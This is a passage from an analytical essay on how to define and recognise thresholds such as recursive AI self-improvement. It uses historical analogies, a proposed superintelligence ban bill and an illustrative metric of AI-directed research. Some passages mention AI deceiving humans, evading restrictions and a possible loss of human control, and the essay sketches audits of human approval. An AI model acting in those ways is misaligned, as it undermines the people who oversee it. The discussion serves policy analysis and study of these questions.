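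Choosing what to measure is also difficult. The obvious measure of the Atlantic circulation is the volume of water it moves, but Lohmann reports that in several models this volume showed no warning signs before a collapse. The share of work people hand over to AI might likewise jump without warning signs, even if some less obvious quantity would have shown them. There is also no second world without AI to use for comparison, as the neighbouring lake was.

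People, unlike fish, can also react to a published warning. Scheffer and colleagues point out that when traders in financial markets discover a predictable pattern, they profit from it until it vanishes. A credible warning about AI could lead governments to step in, or companies to adopt AI faster to get ahead of their rivals. Either reaction would change the trend the warning was based on.

The method may still work on a small scale. A company that uses little AI could give one department unlimited access to it for a week every quarter and count the days until staff return to their old habits. If that takes five days in the first quarter, eight in the next and fifteen after that, the old way of working is losing stability. Comparing the results with a department that had no extra access would show whether habits were changing anyway. Scheffer and colleagues note that such disturbances can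 be too small to risk causing the transition. The result would apply only to that company.

### How revolutionary was the Industrial Revolution?

Even if warnings are unreliable, people may be able to recognise a threshold after crossing it, though dating it can still be difficult. Hardly anyone doubts that the Industrial Revolution changed the world, for example, but economic historians have repeatedly changed their minds about when it happened and how sudden it was.

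Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962) that growth in output per person rose sharply after 1780. Nicholas Crafts revised their figures downwards in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985).

| Period | Growth per person a year, Deane and Cole | Growth per person a year, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.1% | 0.35% |
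| 1801–1831 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Deane and Cole's older figures show output per person doubling between 1780 and 1831, while Crafts's newer figures show it rising by only about a quarter. If we define the Industrial Revolution as growth of at least 1% a year in output per person, it began around 1780 on the older figures but around 1830 on the newer ones. The change in data moved the start date by half a century, even though the threshold stayed the same.

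Much of the revision came from giving cotton less weight. The economic historian Knick Harley had shown that earlier indices of industrial output gave it too much. Suppose that cotton production grows by 7% a year and all other industry by 1%. If cotton makes up 20% of industry, total industrial growth is 2.2%, but if it makes up only 5%, the total is 1.3%. The smaller share lowers total growth even though cotton spinning changed just as dramatically.

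Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution" (1992) that national growth rates are the wrong measure of a revolution. The national average combined Lancashire, where cotton mills transformed whole towns, with parts of southern England that were losing their industry. They also argued that the figures missed much of the work done by women and children. This is a good reason not to rely on a single national date, but it doesn't restore the old growth rates. Anyone who dates each region separately also still has to say what counts as a crossing.

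Occupations give an earlier date. Leigh Shaw-Taylor and E. A. Wrigley reconstructed the occupations of English men from parish records and other sources, and found that much of the shift from farming to manufacturing had happened before 1750. So the change could have begun before 1750 judging by occupations, around 1780 judging by cotton machinery, or around 1830 judging by national growth. The occupational shift came before any rapid growth in income, which suggests that these markers track different parts of a long process.

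People were slow to recognize the Industrial Revolution. French writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the 1830s, but it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884, more than a century after the date he gave for its start. Crafts published the lower growth rates another hundred years later. By comparison, Stripe's choice of 1 January 2026 as the first day of the singularity is very precise.

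### The vote on the Anthropocene

Geologists formally date the boundary between two periods by choosing one point in one layer of rock, ice or sediment. The boundary everywhere on Earth then has the same age as that point. In the early 2000s the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that human influence had ended the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, and started a new one, the Anthropocene. A working group formed in 2009 to study the idea and submitted its formal proposal in October 2023.

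According to IBB-CSIC, a botanical institute in Barcelona, the proposal put the start of the Anthropocene in 1952. The main marker was radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, together with ash from fossil fuels, microplastics and pesticides. The reference point was in the top 10–15 cm of mud in Crawford Lake, Canada. Fallout is a good marker because it reached the whole planet within a few years and will remain detectable for a very long time.

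The responsible subcommission of the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) rejected the proposal in March 2024. Four members voted for it and twelve against, three abstained and three did not vote. The union's statement, reprinted in Climate & Capitalism's *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (2024), lists three objections:

- People had changed the environment long before 1950, for example through early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution.
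- An epoch shorter than a human lifetime fits badly into a timescale whose units last thousands or millions of years.
- Human influence began at different times in different places, so no single date can represent its start.

Two members who had not voted, including the subcommission's chair, challenged the procedure. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* mentions complaints about procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments. The union upheld the vote. Scientists also disagreed about the marker, and some thought plastics or other manufactured materials would have served just as well, according to Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists.

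The working group wanted more time to add further results from Crawford Lake, but the voting members thought the evidence was already clear enough to decide, so a lack of data was not why they rejected the proposal. People could agree that fallout appears in the mud in the early 1950s and still disagree about whether it marks the start of an epoch. Fallout arrived at a convenient time, but it did not cause most of the changes that the word "Anthropocene" refers to. The release of a famous AI model could be just as easy to date and just as poor a guide to when work or science changed.

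Some geologists prefer to call the Anthropocene an event. They compare it to the Great Oxygenation, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. Geologists have never needed to vote on when that began, because an event can start earlier in one place than in another. The term also suits changes that spread gradually through countries and industries, but an event lacks the single date that makes a threshold useful in a law or contract.

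A definition can keep a single date by stating how to combine the local ones. Suppose five countries cross some boundary in 2027, 2029, 2030, 2034 and 2041. The world crosses it in 2027 if one country is enough, in 2030 if the rule requires a majority, and in 2041 if it requires all five. Each rule is clear as long as people agree on it before they see the dates. The geologists' third objection was that their rules did not allow local dates to be combined in any such way.

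IUGS (2024) expects scientists, politicians and the public to go on using the term "Anthropocene" despite the vote, and calls it "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". A word can therefore be useful without an agreed boundary, as long as nobody uses it to claim that the world crossed one on a particular date.

### How long recognition takes

The size of a change largely determines how soon people can recognise it. Suppose the average growth rate rises by *d* percentage points, while growth in single years typically differs from the average by *s* points. If we know the old average exactly and each year's deviation is independent of the last, the rise stands out from chance after about

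*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

years. If *s* was 3 points in eighteenth-century Britain, the rise of 1.1 points that Deane and Cole estimated for 1780 would have taken about 30 years to detect, even with perfect statistics. The 0.35 points that Crafts estimated would have taken about 290 years. It is therefore not surprising that people at the time noticed the new machines but not a new rate of growth.

Economies fluctuate less today. If *s* is 2 points, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year takes about 16 years to recognise, and a rise from 2% to 4% takes four. A jump to Nordhaus's 20% would stand out in the first year's figures, but it would take longer to find out whether the jump was permanent.

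## Defining a threshold without claiming it will be crossed

A crossing can take decades to recognise, so anyone who wants to detect one has to define the threshold beforehand. Someone could object that doing so already amounts to predicting that the world will cross it.

### The inevitability objection

The objection runs as follows:

1. A threshold is a point on a path, like the doorway on the way into a house.
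2. Anyone who names a point on a path assumes that someone is travelling along it.
3. A traveller who keeps going reaches every point on the path.
4. Talk of a threshold therefore asserts that the world will cross it.

The argument's first step is wrong, because a threshold is a point on a scale, not on a path. The boiling point of water and *a* = 0 in the energy function for magnets are exact boundaries even if nothing ever reaches them. A path also requires an account of how the quantity changes over time, which the definition doesn't include. People also define some boundaries because they want nobody to cross them. For example, doctors need to know the fatal dose of a painkiller to keep patients well below it.

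A conditional definition makes this explicit. It has the form "the world crosses the threshold if and when *X* holds". If *X* never holds, the world never crosses the threshold, and the definition is still correct. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of statement:

- Definition: AI research is fully automatic when AI systems carry it out without human help.
- Conditional forecast: if that happens, AI progress will speed up even more.
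- Forecast: it will happen by 2030.

Davidson and Eth asked whether automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion in software. Their answer is a conditional forecast, so it could be right even if nobody ever automates the research. It could also be wrong, even though the definition is clear.

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." The word "yet" suggests that the threshold will be crossed, but the rest of the sentence withdraws that suggestion without contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice used this kind of test to separate what a sentence means from what it only suggests. By that test, talk of a threshold may suggest that crossing it is inevitable, but does not assert it.

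The objection is wrong about what a definition means, but readers may still take a definition as a prediction. For example, Anthropic wrote that self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* restated this as a claim that AI "soon" will be able to advance itself without people, and that AI that builds itself "is on the horizon".

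### Where the objection still holds

Some definitions do assume a path, because their writers derived them by extending a trend. Anthropic introduced recursive self-improvement this way. Its staff delegate more and more of their work to AI, and Anthropic wrote that this trend, "taken far enough", points to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. We can test whether such a definition depends on the forecast by removing the trend and checking what is left. Anthropic's description of the system still works as a definition without the trend. The singular date of a growth curve fails this test because it exists only on the extended curve, which is why defenders of the doomsday formula had to call it a projection and not a forecast.

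The word "approaching" causes similar trouble. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a stop line, travelling at 10 metres a second, and the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car stops after 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so it approaches the line but never reaches it. When Chan and colleagues wrote that the gains from automating AI research were probably approaching the threshold for an explosion, they could have meant only that the distance had shrunk. To judge whether the gains will reach the threshold, a reader also needs to know the remaining distance, the speed, and whether the speed is changing.

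"Eve", "foothills" and "early stages" imply more strongly than "approaching" that the event will happen. Nobody can be on the eve of an event that never happens, so Altman's December remark contains a forecast even though it sounds like a description.

Other writers state the forecast openly. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* says there is "every reason to expect" that AI will eventually surpass people at every cognitive task. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* begins by claiming that "AI progress won’t stop at human-level" and then quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Both forecasts may be right, but they need evidence, which Good's definition doesn't provide.

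### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge accepted the objection's conclusion for a different reason. In 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought every advance in automation brought such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

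A recent decision by Anthropic supports part of this argument. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to train a system only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Vinge would have expected a single competitor to reason this way, but his conclusion also requires that competitors cannot all stop together. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

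A pause in development is much less likely to hold when there are many competitors. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping to it. The chance that all of them do is 77% with five developers and 8% with 50. So Vinge's "someone else" is much more plausible when many groups can afford to build advanced AI than when only a few can.

Detection matters too. Suppose a laboratory that secretly breaks a pause gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if others catch it, which happens with probability *q*. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, or in other words if

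*q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating undetected is three times the loss from being caught, inspectors need a better than 75% chance of catching the cheater. If it is 30 times the loss, they need almost 97%. Anthropic thinks both parts of this problem are severe for AI, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

Its example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors check, which was possible partly because the treaty defined exactly which missiles it covered. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of breaking it.

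Other technologies that people restrained or abandoned give a mixed picture.

| Technology | Competitive advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | The United States used them in 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | The United States gave up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against them and secretly expanded its own |
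| Supersonic airliners | Small, because of cost and noise | The United States stopped funding its project in 1971, and Concorde retired in 2003 |
| Cloned humans | Almost none | Researchers had cloned a sheep by 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person |

Human cloning is the clearest example of a threshold that people can define and could probably reach but are not known to have crossed. The birth of a cloned person is an exact threshold, and no such birth has been confirmed in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because hardly anyone would profit from a cloned person. Nuclear weapons are closer to what Vinge had in mind. Restraint limited how many countries acquired them but did not prevent the first bomb, and Vinge's argument requires only that one group cross the threshold. The Soviet biological weapons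 programme shows that a country can violate a treaty that has no inspections.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics usually reply that engineers, customers and governments make choices at every step. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that each side can be right at a different scale. People have many choices about a particular machine in a particular decade, but over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition removes the societies that refuse useful technology or forces them to adopt it. For example, Japan kept out most foreign technology for two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853 it industrialised quickly to preserve its independence.

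Dafoe's analysis makes Vinge's argument more precise and also weaker. Competition drives the process, so the pressure depends on how strong the competition is and on whether the competitors can make an agreement that holds. The argument is more convincing about the next few centuries than about the next ten years, so it is of little use for judging a threshold with a specific date.

Even Vinge, who considered the crossing inevitable, thought that people could influence what followed. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that people are free to establish the initial conditions.

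### Three futures and a ban

Anthropic described three possible futures without claiming that the threshold would be crossed. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because chips or electricity run short or because larger training runs cannot produce good research judgment. In the second, AI does most of the development while people still choose the direction and judge the results. AI builds its own successors only in the third. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and thought the evidence pointed towards the second future. A reader could reject this forecast and still accept the definition.

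The company also wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". People need to define a threshold if they want to stop before it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law, defines one in legal form. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, gives the aim as preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". A ban makes sense only if crossing the threshold is possible but preventable, so the sponsors have to believe that it is both.

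The Act has boundaries of three kinds.

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed within weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An AI that performed exactly as well as people at every task would therefore meet only the early definition. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

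The temporary pause applies to "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company can calculate before training starts whether a system will reach this threshold. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ after 29 days. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

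The Act also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

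The inevitability objection has some force against the phrase "could lead to". To decide whether a trait is a precursor, a court would need a theory of how superintelligence develops. Almost any ability, including writing programs, could lead to it under some theory. The listed traits avoid this problem, because a court can check whether a system deceives people without knowing what deception leads to. Drug laws similarly list the chemicals that people may not trade freely.

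Reason objects that the traits describe AI that people already use. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, AI has already crossed that threshold, and the Act would have to reverse the crossing because it could no longer prevent it. This is a strong objection to using the traits as an early warning, but not to banning systems that are already dangerous. It also shows that a list of precursors can itself be a set of thresholds, some of which AI has already crossed.

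Gary Marcus opposes the Act for another reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, but thinks that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. This dispute is about what to do at a boundary, and people on both sides could use the same definition. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also seeks a ban.

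Legislation can also define a threshold without predicting whether it will be crossed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would set up a testing programme. According to the text on congress.wiki, one purpose of the programme is to help Congress determine whether AI systems have the potential to reach superintelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguished between inventing new methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. Inventions can come quickly, but companies, hospitals and courts have to reorganise their work before they benefit. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from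 electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years.

In a September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about whether that was likely, so they could agree on a conditional statement about a threshold without sharing a forecast.

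The large mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the normal-technology view, because they concern what AI can do and not how quickly organisations change. Anthropic similarly argues that even a fully self-improving AI could not find out in a month what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election that a constitution has fixed.

However, people who hold this view also have to say what would show it to be wrong. If they count every invention as fast and every delay in using it as normal, nothing could count against it. They might agree, for example, that the view fails if AI does half of all paid work within five years of being able to do it. Electricity and computers took much longer to spread, so that would be hard to call normal.

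### Consequences that come too late

Many researchers avoid the word "singularity" and speak of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined this in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition has the advantage of covering many different systems, because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. But people can apply it only after the transition, and they would have to show that AI caused the change. Dating the transition could also be hard, since historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began.

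Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made the definition more precise in 2020. World growth rose about tenfold during the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year, so she defined transformative AI as software that would raise growth tenfold again, from about 3% to about 30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Just as a vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, a program could meet this definition while the world economy still grew at 3%.

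This removes the long wait but makes the threshold hard to measure. We can test a vase by dropping another one from the same factory, but there is no second economy in which to try the software. Researchers would have to estimate its effect from a model, and the estimate would depend on the model's assumptions. The part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act about disempowering humanity is even harder to test, because a complete test would be a catastrophe. Regulators would have to test the separate abilities needed to disempower humanity, and people could disagree about which ones those are.

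### Grains of sand and research tasks

Ancient Greek philosophers asked how many grains of sand make a heap. Ten thousand grains make one, and taking away a single grain never turns a heap into something else. If we repeat that step often enough, one grain is still a heap. The phrase "greatly accelerate" in the Act leads to the same paradox:

1. A tenfold acceleration of AI research is great.
2. If an acceleration is great, one that is smaller by 0.01 is great too.
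3. After 900 such steps, a factor of 1, which is no acceleration at all, is great.

The case is real. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. People could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts as great.

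Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know, so one of the 900 steps does lead from a great acceleration to one that isn't great. Kit Fine's approach, supervaluationism, is more useful for a definition. It counts a statement as true only if it is true under every reasonable way of making the vague word exact. Suppose any boundary between 1.5 and 5 would be reasonable. Then a factor of 10 is certainly great, a factor of 1.1 certainly isn't, and a factor of 2 is undecided. A vague threshold can therefore give clear answers outside that range.

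A law must also settle cases near the boundary, especially when violators face up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Lawmakers usually respond by choosing a number. People mature gradually, but 18 is a workable voting age because everyone can check it. Similarly, AI capabilities don't change suddenly at 10²⁵ operations, but the number only has to be clear and roughly in the right place to work as a legal threshold.

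The word "most" can be just as vague, although it seems numerical. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies it to domains or tasks, and a US defence bill on congress.wiki also uses it to define artificial general intelligence. Suppose AI beats people at 30 of 50 kinds of office task and at none of 30 kinds of manual task, which is 30 of 80, or 38%. If someone then divides each office task into four smaller ones, the AI wins 120 of 230, or 52%, and crosses the threshold without having changed. A definition that uses "most" therefore needs a fixed list of tasks.

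### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Volkswagen is an extreme example. Regulators measured the exhaust of its diesel cars in a laboratory, and the company installed software that detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

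AI thresholds give people reasons to cheat in both directions. A company that would have to stop at 10²⁵ operations could end its training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴. It could also legitimately stay under the limit by improving its software. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the limit.

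A company that benefits from crossing a threshold has an incentive to declare it crossed early. OpenAI had this incentive because its investment agreement with Microsoft gave it more freedom once it had built AGI, while Microsoft had a reason to deny that it had. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel takes the decision away from the companies with a stake in it, but it does not make the definition of AGI any clearer.

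The meaning of a measure such as lines of code depends on what people do with it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so the eightfold rise did not come from employees chasing a bonus. If a law required a pause at a tenfold rise, the company could delete comments or combine lines to stay below it. If investors treated the same figure as a sign of success, the company could add comments or split lines to raise it. In either case, later figures would not be comparable with earlier ones.

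Outsiders can reduce the problem by doing the measuring, keeping some test tasks secret, and checking a random sample of the underlying records. They can also combine measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time, such as electricity use and the number of experiments. None of these precautions works permanently, so a definition used for regulation needs regular review. But whoever changes it should publish results under both the old and new versions for some time, because people could otherwise mistake a change of definition for a crossing of the threshold.

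### Announcements that change what happens

People also react to what others say about a threshold. For decades, chipmakers planned their research around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The forecast came true partly because each company expected its rivals to keep to the schedule.

Let *p* be the probability of a crossing that a forecaster announces, and *f*(*p*) the real probability after everyone has reacted to the announcement. The announcement is accurate only if *p* = *f*(*p*). Suppose an announcement encourages investment, so *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*. A forecaster who says 50% is then right, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists as long as people's reactions change continuously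 with the forecast.

But reactions can be abrupt. Suppose the real probability of a crossing is 80% if nobody intervenes, and governments impose a ban that lowers it to 10% whenever the announced probability is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the real probability to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no public forecast can be accurate. The threshold is still well defined, because its definition doesn't depend on how likely a crossing is.

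The image people use for a threshold can affect how they react to it. In a speech that Roll Call quotes, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which treats the threshold as a finish line and gives every competitor a reason to hurry. Sanders spoke of "racing towards a cliff", according to Stan, which gives them a reason to slow down. Both men may be talking about the same level of AI. If enough people see the threshold as a finish line, Vinge's premise about competition becomes truer.

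Anthropic intended its June report to shape people's expectations. Jack Clark told Axios that it was best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. Nolan reports that some observers suspected a different purpose, because the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before. The evidence could be accurate under either motive, but an announcement by someone who profits from belief in a crossing should carry less weight than a measurement that outsiders can repeat.

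### One definition and three futures

The following definition is only an illustration, but it includes everything a definition needs. It concerns the threshold at which AI directs the research that produces new AI.

- Quantity: the share of computing power for AI research that goes to experiments no person chose or approved.
- Value: at least 90%.
- Period: four calendar quarters in a row.
- Scope: the five companies in the world that used the most computing power for AI research in the previous year, taken together.
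- Failure condition: the threshold remains uncrossed if the share is below 90% in any of the four quarters, if any of the companies withholds its records, or if total research computing falls below a tenth of its 2026 level.

A company could keep its share low by having someone approve every experiment without reading the proposal. To prevent this, outside auditors would secretly add some badly flawed proposals. Approvals would count as human decisions only if staff rejected at least half of the proposals the auditors had added.

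The table assumes a share of 30% at the start of 2027 in all three futures, and in the slow one the share stays at 30% all year. The starting value can't be taken from Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research work, because a person still supervised that work.

| Future | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The share climbs to 90% by the end of 2027 and stays above it | Crossed at the end of 2028 |
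| Slow | The share rises by five percentage points each January | Crossed at the end of 2039 |
| Halted | The share reaches 55%, and in 2029 a treaty stops nearly all AI research | Not crossed while the treaty holds |

The definition determines whether the threshold is crossed in each of the three futures without predicting which one will happen. The clause about total computing power matters in the halted future because, without it, a single forgotten program that kept running experiments by itself after the treaty could bring the share to 100%.

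The choice of 90% is partly arbitrary, and it matters more in the slow future. At 80%, the slow crossing would come at the end of 2037, two years earlier. If the share in the fast future rises by five points a month in late 2027, the same change would make the crossing only about three months earlier. People who expect rapid change therefore have less reason to argue about the exact number.

The definition leaves much open. In the fast future, AI directs almost all AI research, but a shortage of chips could still keep progress from accelerating. The exponent *r* could be above or below 1. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals and courts will take decades to change. The crossing could lead to new medicines or to a loss of human control, and the share would be the same in both cases. The crossing could also be temporary, since the definition does not require permanence. If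 people took back half of the decisions in 2030, the threshold would still have been crossed in 2028.

In the slow future, AI could transform the economy long before 2039 while people still chose most of the experiments. In the halted future, nobody would learn whether the threshold could have been crossed, so Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can would remain untested. A secret project outside the five companies could cross the same threshold without affecting the result. The scope could be widened to include such a project, but auditors would still have to find it.
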